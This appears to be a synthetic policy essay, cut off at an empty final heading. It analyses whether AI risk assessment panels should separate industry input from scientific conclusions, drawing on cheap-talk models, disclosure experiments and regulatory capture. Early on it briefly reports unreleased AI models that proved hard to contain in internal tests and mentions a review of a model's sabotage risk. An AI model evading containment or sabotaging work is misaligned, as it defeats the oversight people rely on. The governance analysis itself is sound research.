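# Separating Stakeholder Input from Scientific Judgment in AI Risk Assessment Bodies

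## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

An AI risk assessment body is a group of experts that a government or international organisation appoints to judge what harms artificial intelligence could cause, how likely they are and how severe they would be. Its members gather and weigh published research, test results and incident records, then sign a report that lawmakers and regulators can use. Recent examples are the European Union's scientific panel, set up under its AI Act, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

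*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a similar proposal slightly earlier, for a Commission on Frontier AI modelled partly on the UN's climate panel. It called for experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology, and warned that the choice of members would affect the commission's impartiality and legitimacy. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which illustrates the difficulty that many of the people who understand the newest systems are employed by the companies that sell them.

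### What developers know

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, developers (the companies that build AI models) know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check, because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of the imbalance between developers and outsiders, including documentation of design decisions, logs of how a system behaves in use, and computing power. Access to the model alone would therefore leave much of the imbalance in place.

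Unreleased models are the hardest case. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that staff have found these models difficult to contain in internal tests. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents. A panel that read only published work would assess weaker systems than the ones already running. Regulators are not much better informed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, and that the law can require a regulator to show that a company falls under its rules before it can demand the facts needed to show this, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

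The work of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, shows what an outsider gains from access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the group access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. In a separate review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Being able to ask questions probably matters as much as seeing the passages, since a reader of a finished document cannot ask what a test left out. METR wrote the conclusions itself, so an assessment can use inside knowledge without having a company among its authors, but METR had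 that knowledge only because the companies agreed to share it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers more regularly share information about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. A panel could ask for information on these topics, but without legal powers it would still depend on companies being willing to answer.

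### Why their interest is a problem

The developer pays if a finding of serious risk delays a product or brings new rules, but much of the harm from the risk itself would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an ordinary market failure and adds that competition makes it worse, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect developers to have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate risks to any international assessment body.

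A developer could also be biased toward overstating risk, since an alarming finding might make its models look powerful or justify rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. People within a company also hold different views. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, so a panel may hear something quite different from a company's policy director than from its safety researchers.

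### Conflicts of interest, capture and legitimacy

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's judgment or reasonably appear to. Because appearances count, an expert can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. To deal with conflicts, a body can ask for a declaration of interests, which is a written list of ties that the body publishes or keeps confidential. It can require recusal, meaning that the expert withdraws from the matter concerned. It can also admit the person as an observer, who may attend and sometimes speak but has no part in drafting or deciding.

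Risk assessment is the scientific judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management is the policy decision about how to respond. Estimating how much a model would help a novice build a biological weapon is part of assessment, and deciding to block the model's release is part of management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "risk management" more broadly, for the whole process from identifying risks to governing them. The narrower distinction is useful here because companies have a good claim to be heard on management decisions, which will impose costs on them, but a much weaker claim to vote on what the evidence shows. The line between the two does blur, because science alone cannot settle which harms experts should study or how much evidence is enough.

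Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests it is supposed to assess or regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the theory to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The paper argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and a large information gap make AI especially prone to capture. Capture is hard to prove because when a panel reaches the conclusion a company hoped for, the company may have been right.

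Keeping companies off a panel prevents only some forms of capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and 9 the management of information. A company can do all four without a seat on the panel, though these counts reflect the experts' impressions and do not measure influence.

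Information capture occurs when a company or other interested party gains control over a body by controlling or flooding the evidence that the body relies on. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described flooding in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She observed that US agencies must by law consider everything participants send them, but nothing requires participants to be brief. Letters, meetings, technical comments and appeals pile up, groups with less money drop out, and the best-resourced party comes to dominate the outcome. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when nobody intends it.

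Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in AI policy by extracting the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations. They found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They conclude that public comments alone are an unlikely means of capture. That seems right, but their comparison holds the length of a comment constant, and volume was a large part of Wagner's worry. The citations also don't cover private briefings or unpublished tests. For an AI panel, too little information looks like a bigger danger than too much, because a developer can steer a conclusion without making a false statement by choosing which internal results to hand over.

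A body has legitimacy when those affected by its findings accept that it has the right to make them and that it reached them fairly. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* distinguishes political legitimacy, which governments confer on institutions that respond to their priorities, from scientific credibility, which rests on rigour and the freedom to report unwelcome evidence. Heavy government involvement damages credibility, but policymakers ignore the findings of a completely isolated body. Companies that consider a body unfair can ignore it and can also stop sharing information with it.

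### Six stages and three designs

Outsiders can influence an assessment at six stages: setting the questions, supplying evidence, reviewing drafts, writing, concluding and approving. The phrase "involving industry" is therefore vague unless it specifies the stage. A company that supplies test data influences the evidence, a company scientist who drafts the chapter on those data influences the writing, and one who can block the group's agreement influences the conclusion. Approval usually belongs to governments, which may accept a finished text or insist on changes. Influence at the early stages also matters, because a panel that is never asked about unreleased models will not reach a conclusion about them.

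Stakeholders are all those with an interest in the outcome, including companies, civil society groups, trade unions and governments. Three designs differ in how much they involve stakeholders. In the first, which the EU chose for its AI Act, a scientific panel weighs the evidence and signs the conclusions, while stakeholders advise through a separate forum but do not write or decide anything scientific. The second puts experts with industry ties on the panel, under limits such as a cap on their number, declarations of interests and recusal. The third, open participation, involves stakeholders the most, since they take part in the work on roughly equal terms with everyone else.

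All three had supporters in the spring of 2025, when UN negotiators consulted on a first draft of the rules for their panel. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, argued for company scientists on the panel because the private sector produces many AI breakthroughs and has much of the expertise. It welcomed disclosure of interests and asked for equitable representation of all sectors in the working groups. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, wanted stakeholders to have the same opportunity to participate as governments. It also wanted "non-siloed participation" for all, which amounts to an objection to a separate forum.

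The industry position has a serious argument behind it. An engineer in the drafting group can correct a misreading of a test immediately, whereas an advisory forum may notice it months later, if the panel shows it the passage at all. But the same engineer can soften a sentence about an employer's model, and colleagues who know less about the model may not see why the change matters. Another weakness of open participation is that attendance costs money. In the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three researchers asked for safeguards against both corporate capture and domination by governments, for disclosure that continues after appointment, and for a structured role for civil society. They warned that participation without resources would reinforce existing imbalances of power.

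### The Oxford proposal

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), two of them at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made the most detailed case for separation in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which reworked the UN draft that April. Trager had also co-written the 2023 paper on a Commission on Frontier AI. The proposal centres on an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government, who would meet monthly and write an annual report. The rule excludes current employees of a company or government and anyone who earns significant consulting fees from one, but it admits former employees. It does not mention shares, so it is unclear whether a former employee who still owns part of a developer could serve.

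Industry would advise the committee through a council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI. Civil society would have a parallel council. Each council would meet the committee at least three times a year, starting early in the drafting, and would comment on working drafts of the annual report. A council could add footnotes to the report if its members agreed unanimously. Unanimity would be hard to reach in the industry council, which includes competitors, and it would stop one large developer from using the footnotes to promote its own position.

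Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts each would prepare the material. The groups would cover capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Morse and colleagues depart from strict separation by suggesting that the committee consider appointing up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society to each group, at most 12 of the 60 to 80 experts.

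Their reasons are each easy to follow. A committee without ties establishes scientific credibility. Regular meetings with industry matter because people there have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it through a predictable process. The working groups may include experts with ties because the panel needs the most up-to-date information. Together, though, these reasons suggest some doubt that an industry council could deliver everything the panel needs, since the working groups would then have no need of tied experts. The best reply is probably that a council can pass on facts, but interpreting them takes someone who has worked with the systems and takes part throughout the discussions.

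The cap of three also protects less than it appears to. Working groups would decide by consensus, so a single member could block agreement. A norm of including all credible positions reduces this risk, since a dissenter could settle for a paragraph presenting their view. The groups would also publish preliminary drafts before consulting the expert committee on the final versions, so text that industry-tied experts helped write could reach the public before that consultation.

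Governments would have more power than companies. A council of 40 member states would approve the committee's members and the annual report. It could also rewrite the report's language by a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes if all 40 states vote. The table lists these powers by stage.

| Stage | Routes for industry | Routes for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Setting questions | Tied experts help identify topics for special reports | The UN resolution fixes the four subjects; the states' council can request special reports |
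| Supplying evidence | Industry council; tied experts in working groups | Government AI safety institutes |
| Reviewing drafts | Industry council comments on working drafts | States' council reviews the annual report |
| Writing | Up to three tied experts per working group; unanimous footnotes | Any state on the council can add a dissenting footnote |
| Concluding | Tied experts share in working-group consensus; none on the expert committee | None on the expert committee |
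| Approving | None | States' council approves, and can amend, by two-thirds |

Morse and colleagues defend the states' role as a way to win political support without the delays of full consensus. But that role leaves the final text much better protected from company influence than from government influence.

### Three tests

A separate forum is justified only if it passes three tests, which also apply to the alternatives. First, it must get useful information to the panel. It does so if the panel learns something it could not have read elsewhere, and this changes an estimate or exposes a mistake. Attendance lists and meeting counts are weak evidence of that.

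The conclusions also have to be free of bias. Experts without company ties can still be biased, because they can have other funders, other loyalties or reputations to protect. Bias is unusually hard to detect in AI risk assessment because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. Much of the useful evidence has to come from other fields, where researchers can compare experts with and without ties or compare a panel's old findings with what happened later.

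Finally, the affected parties have to accept that the result was reached fairly, and they may disagree about whether it was. A company might welcome a report because it is weak, and a campaign group might reject a sound one because a developer's employee helped to write it. Jackson and colleagues expect some conflict between acceptance and effectiveness. In their view, broad participation can raise legitimacy but make agreement harder and allow strategic pressure, while a small specialist body may work faster but struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

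## What theory predicts about advice from interested experts

The case for a separate forum assumes that a panel can learn from people it has good reason to distrust. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models in which one party has information and another makes the decision. The models leave out a lot, including legitimacy, but they give definite results about when an interested expert is worth hearing, and one of those results counts against separation.

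### Advice that nobody can check

The usual starting point is Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message does not itself affect either side's payoff and the receiver cannot verify the message. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

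In a simple example, an AI model's true safety is a number x between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). The developer knows x. The panel knows only that x is equally likely to be any value in that range, and it has to publish a verdict on the same scale. The panel's loss is the squared distance between its verdict and x. The developer wants a verdict of x + b, where b measures the developer's bias. If b is 0.05 and x is 0.60, the developer wants a verdict of 0.65.

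Under this conflict, the developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the panel took numbers at face value, the developer would report 0.65. The panel would learn to mark reports down, and the developer would inflate them further, until the reports were no longer informative. A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the developer names one of several ranges and the panel responds with the midpoint of that range. For developers near the boundary between two ranges to name the right one, a developer whose model sits exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints. The verdict this developer wants, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints, which requires each range to be 4b longer than the one below it.

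With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. Four would not fit, because even if the first had zero length, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The panel's three possible verdicts are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A developer at the upper cut-off of 0.467 wants 0.517, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.733.

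"Very safe" is therefore the least informative report the developer can give, because it covers more than half the scale, while "dangerous" places the true value in the bottom 13 percent. People tend to believe experts who speak against their own interest, and in this model that tendency is justified.

Hearing a mildly biased developer still removes about four-fifths of the panel's expected loss. Within a range of length L the average squared error is L²/12, and x falls in that range with probability L, so the expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over the three ranges, or 0.016. With no advice the panel would publish 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or 0.083. The four-fifths reduction is the best case, though, because there is always another equilibrium in which the panel ignores the developer and the developer, expecting this, says nothing useful.

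The developer is also worse off when the panel doesn't believe it. Its expected loss is the panel's loss plus b², about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting x truthfully, the panel would always be right and the developer would lose only 0.0025. A company with a small bias therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders verify its reports.

Laboratory subjects often reveal more than they would in the model's most informative equilibrium, although, as the model predicts, they reveal less as interests diverge (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026, *Truthful AI Advisors*). In the same paper's tests of language models as senders, most models stated the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. On a measure where 1 means full revelation, the models averaged about 0.82 at b = 0.12, whereas theory predicts 0.18. A company's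 legal and policy staff have more practice at strategic communication than student volunteers, so the laboratory results probably overstate how much such staff would reveal.

An audience can subtract an expert's bias only if it knows to do so. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) models a financial adviser whose clients include both sophisticated people and naive ones who follow recommendations literally. If a share p of the audience is sophisticated, then in one equilibrium the adviser reports x + b/(1 − p), where x is the truth and b is the adviser's bias. Sophisticated clients work out the truth exactly. Naive clients are worse off than if everyone were naive, because the adviser exaggerates more to make up for the sceptics. If a company has a bias of 0.05 towards overstating safety and half its audience is sophisticated, its report overstates safety by 0.1. If a forum publishes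 what companies tell it, the scientists may read the submissions correctly while ministers and journalists do not.

### Letting the developer decide

The panel could instead let the developer choose the verdict. The developer would pick x + b, and the panel would lose b². At b = 0.05 that is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from listening to advice and then deciding. The table repeats the calculation for larger biases. The column with a ceiling covers the case where the developer may choose any verdict up to 1 − b.

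| Bias b | Credible messages | Loss if the panel hears advice | Loss if the developer decides | Loss if the developer decides under a ceiling | Loss with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 (empty) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.2, the developer can credibly say only whether x is above or below 0.1, so it sends the same message about nearly all models. The panel still does better to let the developer decide than to hear the message and decide for itself. Once b reaches 0.25, no informative message is credible. Above about 0.289, the panel does better to ignore the developer than to let it decide.

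Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the result holds beyond this example. A decision-maker does better to hand control to an informed expert than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. A developer that decides will use everything it knows but distort the outcome by b, while one that only advises has to be vague about what it knows to be believed. When b is small, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, while the loss from delegation is proportional to b², so halving the bias halves the first loss and cuts the second to a quarter.

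Taken literally, this result supports letting company scientists write the conclusions, but only if the panel leaves those conclusions unchanged. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A panel that can rewrite a company's draft has kept the decision for itself, so in the model it is only receiving advice. Because the gain comes from letting the expert decide, the result gives little support to the compromise in which tied experts write text that untied experts then revise.

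The model also assumes that the panel knows only what the developer tells it. If the panel's own evidence already places x within a band half as wide as the full scale, ignoring the developer gives an expected loss of 0.021, while letting the developer decide at b = 0.2 still gives 0.04. Independent evidence therefore makes delegation less attractive. It also makes talk less useful, because in the narrower band cheap talk conveys no information once the bias reaches 0.125, instead of 0.25. A well-informed panel has less to gain from a developer's opinion and should use its meetings to ask for data.

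Another assumption is that the developer already has the relevant knowledge, but in practice companies choose which tests to run. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019) models an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision alone gathers information that serves their own interests. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker may have reason to gather information useful to both, and in such cases the decision-maker does better by taking advice than by delegating the decision. This fits AI well, because a company with sole authority to judge its system's safety would have little reason to run the test most likely to embarrass it.

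The bias, b, is also hard to measure. It may differ between a company's engineers and its executives, and it may change as a product launch approaches. Delegating to the company seems reasonable for a description of how a training run worked, because the company knows nearly everything about the run and cares little about the wording. Delegation looks much worse for a verdict on whether the company's main product is dangerous.

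If the panel could bind itself to a rule in advance, its best choice would be a ceiling. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other binding rule does better in this setting, even one that involves chance. At b = 0.3, where plain delegation fails and advice is empty, the ceiling is 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.054. Roughly, the panel could accept a developer's claim that a model is dangerous or middling, but never that it is very safe. However, a scientific panel could hardly promise to publish a verdict below the ceiling even if it later found reason to disagree with it.

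Without a binding rule, the panel could use a neutral go-between who hears the developer in private and then makes a recommendation. Goltsman and colleagues found that this improves on direct talk when the developer's bias, b, is between 1/8 and 1/2, but only if the go-between sometimes randomises. A go-between who only relays or censors messages adds nothing, because the developer could have done the same. Scientists are unlikely to accept deliberate noise in their evidence, so the result about relaying is more useful here. It implies that a forum secretariat that just passes on company views would add nothing to a direct conversation. When b is below 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best go-between, which is a modest point in favour of repeated meetings.

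### Evidence that a panel can check

These predictions change when the developer can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of theory, in which an informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie, to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose the developer has a test result that reveals x, wants the highest verdict it can get, and can either show the result or stay silent. If the panel treated silence as average and published 0.5, every developer with a result above 0.5 would show it. The silent developers would then have results below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too. The argument repeats until only the worst possible developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. The panel can therefore get developers to disclose without forcing them if it assumes the worst about whatever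 it does not see and says beforehand that it will.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has the lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer will wonder what other charts the salesman isn't showing. But the buyer has to know that other charts exist, and this is the weak point for AI panels. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer ran a certain test, and only the developer knows whether it did. A developer with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never ran the test. The panel averages over both possibilities and scores silence at 0.41, so the developer hides any result below 0.41. If the panel were 90 percent sure that the developer had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 0.24.

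A list of the tests a developer has run can be more useful than another presentation of results. Registering tests before running them would also help, as would legal powers to demand information. None of these measures can provide results from a test the company decided not to run. A panel also needs people who can judge whether a flattering result is sound.

Requiring experts to declare their interests may lead them to share less of what they know. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studied a seller who can disclose information about an object's value to a buyer who does not know how profitable the sale would be. The seller uses disclosure to steer buyers toward the more profitable objects. A rule that reveals profitability removes the reason to steer, so the seller may disclose less about value. This probably matters more for a consultant with several clients than for a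 developer, whose interest in its own model is already known.

### Rival advisers and paid advocates

Whether a decision-maker benefits from hearing several members of a forum depends on how their biases compare. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting the second and can rely on the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

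If the developers on an industry council all want lighter rules, consulting the whole council would therefore reveal little more than talking to its most candid member. A company might want to point out flaws in a rival's model, but it would usually lack the inside knowledge to do so. Civil society groups tend to favor stricter rules, but they usually lack that knowledge too. A company's own worried safety researchers best fit Krishna and Morgan's assumptions, because they know what the executives know but want something different. A forum open only to official company representatives will exclude them.

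In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who will bother to look for evidence. A single investigator might have to look for signs that a model is dangerous and signs that it is safe, with a reward that depends only on the panel's final decision. If the investigator finds both, the findings may cancel out and leave the panel at its default position, as if the investigator had found nothing. The second search brings no reward, so the investigator may not do it. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, will both search. But each may hide evidence that hurts their own case, so the arrangement works only if the opponent has a fair chance of uncovering it.

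Developers already employ well-paid advocates. Most proposals for AI panels include no equally equipped opponent, and equal seats in a forum do not create one. The *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* raised resources as a question of fairness, but this theory suggests that resources also determine how much evidence a panel sees. Funding independent testing would probably help the panel more than adding a civil society seat.

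### Information capture

The economic models assume that a receiver can absorb any amount of evidence without effort. Wagner drops that assumption and blames information capture on what the writer Clay Shirky called filter failure. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs and trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence, so lawyers must sort their material before submitting it. US regulators have no comparable protection against excessive information, and court rulings even encourage participants to send too much. Wagner cites the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations are short of attention rather than information.

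Poorer groups drop out partly because of cost and partly because highly technical disputes are hard to explain to their donors. The regulator's staff are then left with a one-sided record and a credible threat of litigation from the only party still involved, and they may even be relieved when industry drafts the rule. Secrecy adds to the problem because it also makes it more expensive for others to find things out.

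Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters tested part of this theory in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of US air pollution standards for more than 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, against 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry sent about 81 percent of the formal comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Changes after the comment period favoured industry by four to one. The imbalance in access is striking, but the changes were not necessarily wrong, since factory operators may have spotted real mistakes. Wagner also cites a critic, the legal scholar Steven Croley, who argued that opposing groups can usually rebut one-sided information and that there was little or no evidence for the theory. The first part of his argument is hard to sustain for these rules, at least before a proposal appears,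 because public interest groups had so little contact with the agency at that stage.

A separate forum for stakeholders determines who sits on which body. It does not limit how much material companies send or require them to send the information that matters, and its regular meetings give them another way to submit material. In the air pollution study, most contact took place outside formal procedures, where a rule about panel membership would have had no effect.

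An AI panel has some advantages over a US regulator. In general, nobody can sue it over a paragraph, and it need not answer every submission. It could set page limits, ask for a summary with the data attached, and refuse late material. Wagner proposed filters on participants and suggested science advisory panels to counter one-sided pressure. Such rules would deal with flooding but not with selective disclosure.

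### Facts and values

The argument so far depends on there being a true x for the panel to find. Scholars of science and technology have long doubted that the science in risk assessment separates neatly from the politics. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise US environmental and drug regulators. She found that advisers and officials negotiate case by case where science ends and policy begins, and that advisory committees gain much of their authority from this negotiation. Calling a question "scientific" is an exercise of power because it determines who may answer the question.

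A panel asked whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon has to choose whether to compare it with giving the novice a search engine or last year's model. It also has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is "significant", and how sure to be before calling the model dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the panel should call the model dangerous once the probability passes 10 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait for 50 percent. Two panels using these different thresholds would publish opposite verdicts even if they agreed that the probability was 30 percent, and neither would have made a scientific mistake.

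The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, recommended in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that analysis and deliberation inform each other throughout the process, with interested and affected parties involved from the framing of the problem onward. A technically excellent assessment of the wrong question is of little use to the people who must live with the decision. On this view, if a forum is first consulted on a finished draft, many of the important choices have already been made.

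The same council had made the classic case for separating risk assessment from policy decisions thirteen years earlier, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Critics at the time suspected agencies of adjusting their risk estimates to fit decisions they had already made. The Red Book divided assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure and characterising the overall risk. It recommended that agencies keep these steps conceptually distinct from deciding what to do, and make written assessments available for others to examine. It acknowledged that judgment enters at every step, and recommended that agencies adopt written guidelines in advance for the gaps that science could not fill, so that nobody could choose a convenient assumption after seeing its effect on the result.

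That remedy still looks like a good answer to much of Jasanoff's argument. The panel in the example can publish its 30 percent figure, let governments set the threshold, and announce its comparison group before seeing the results. Some value judgments will remain, but readers can find and dispute them much more easily than when everything is combined in a single negotiated verdict.

The Red Book, however, separated the task of assessing risks from the task of deciding what to do about them, whereas a separate forum for stakeholders separates people. The Red Book committee advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, partly because assessors need to know what decision their work will serve. A panel of scientists without company ties can breach the Red Book's division by recommending a ban, and a company toxicologist can respect it by only estimating a dose-response curve.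 Arguments for one division therefore do not automatically support the other. Economic theory about biased advice and the measured bias in sponsored studies support keeping companies away from the conclusions.

Jasanoff's argument also supports both a role for stakeholders and limits on that role. If value judgments occur throughout an assessment, independent scientists have no special right to make them alone, and stakeholders have a claim to influence the questions and assumptions. But letting a developer write the conclusions also becomes riskier, because its interests can influence each judgment without anyone stating a falsehood. *Understanding Risk* called for many affected parties to take part, and developers are only one of them. The most defensible reading is that stakeholders should have their greatest influence before the results come in, and that the scientists should explain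 their choices afterwards.

### Predictions

If these arguments are right, the record of real assessment bodies should show certain patterns.

- Companies' contributions should change a panel's estimates mainly when they include data that the panel can check. General assurances of safety should change little, and admissions of danger should count for more than either their length or their tone would suggest.
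- Industry authors should help most on technical questions where they know much more than anyone else and have little at stake in the answer. They should do most damage where one finding could cost their employer a market. If bodies with many industry authors reached accurate conclusions even then, the cheap-talk model would be a poor guide to professional scientists.
- Companies should disclose more when a panel already knows which tests exist, and bad results should otherwise go missing more often than good ones.
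- Forums that include well-resourced opponents should uncover more than forums in which companies mostly hear each other. Adding unfunded members should make little difference.
- Where a body keeps companies out of the writing but places no limits on what they submit or withhold, their influence should reappear in the choice of topics and in the evidence base. Finding no such shift would count against Wagner.
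- Disputes over fairness should be fewer where stakeholders helped to set the questions and the panel published its assumptions in advance, even if the same stakeholders had no part in the conclusions.

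## Experiments and statistical studies of conflicts of interest

The economic models take the size of an expert's bias as given. To measure it, researchers need many experts, some with company ties and some without, who judge the same questions. Medicine has far more such cases than AI, because US drug regulators publish their advisers' votes and most medical papers state who paid for the trial. Medical data also let researchers compare the bias of the people on a panel with the bias in the studies they read, which matters for the design of a forum.

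### Disclosing a conflict

A body could let conflicted experts advise freely and rely on declarations of interests to warn everyone else. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this idea with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design. The participants were 147 students, who acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the more accurate their own estimate was. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and the experimenters told only some estimators about this.

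The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Cain also paid advisers for accurate private guesses, which show how far they exaggerated. Their suggestions exceeded these guesses by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of about $0.50 to $7.10 for the difference between these two amounts. Disclosure therefore probably made the advice worse, but by an uncertain amount.

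Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but not far enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt free to push harder once the listener had been warned, or because they wanted to offset the discount they expected the listener to apply. Ottaviani's model of financial advice predicts the second response.

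Cain points out a flaw in the experiment. Most students guessed too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house sale prices, which participants estimated more accurately, and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000.

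Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the house-price work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019. Sah again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice, but found little or no sign that it made listeners' estimates less accurate. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

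Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair. Church and Kuang themselves acknowledged that their system punished bad advisers with certainty once a listener asked for it.

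Both sets of results could apply to an AI panel. If a company offers an opinion that an unreleased model is safe, nobody can easily show that the opinion was biased, so declaring interests would do little good and might do harm. Reporting a test score that another laboratory can reproduce is closer to the situation in the experiments where disclosure worked. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but an AI panel cannot take its questions about one company's internal model to a competitor.

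Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to reject face to face. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people who learned of a conflict could trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser wanted. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases when people can reject the advice out of the adviser's sight. A panel can easily arrange this by hearing from companies and then deliberating without them.

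Cain describes a small unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Their answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and a warning that the number came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference. Panel members could reduce this effect by writing down their own estimates before they see the developer's.

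### A company among the researchers

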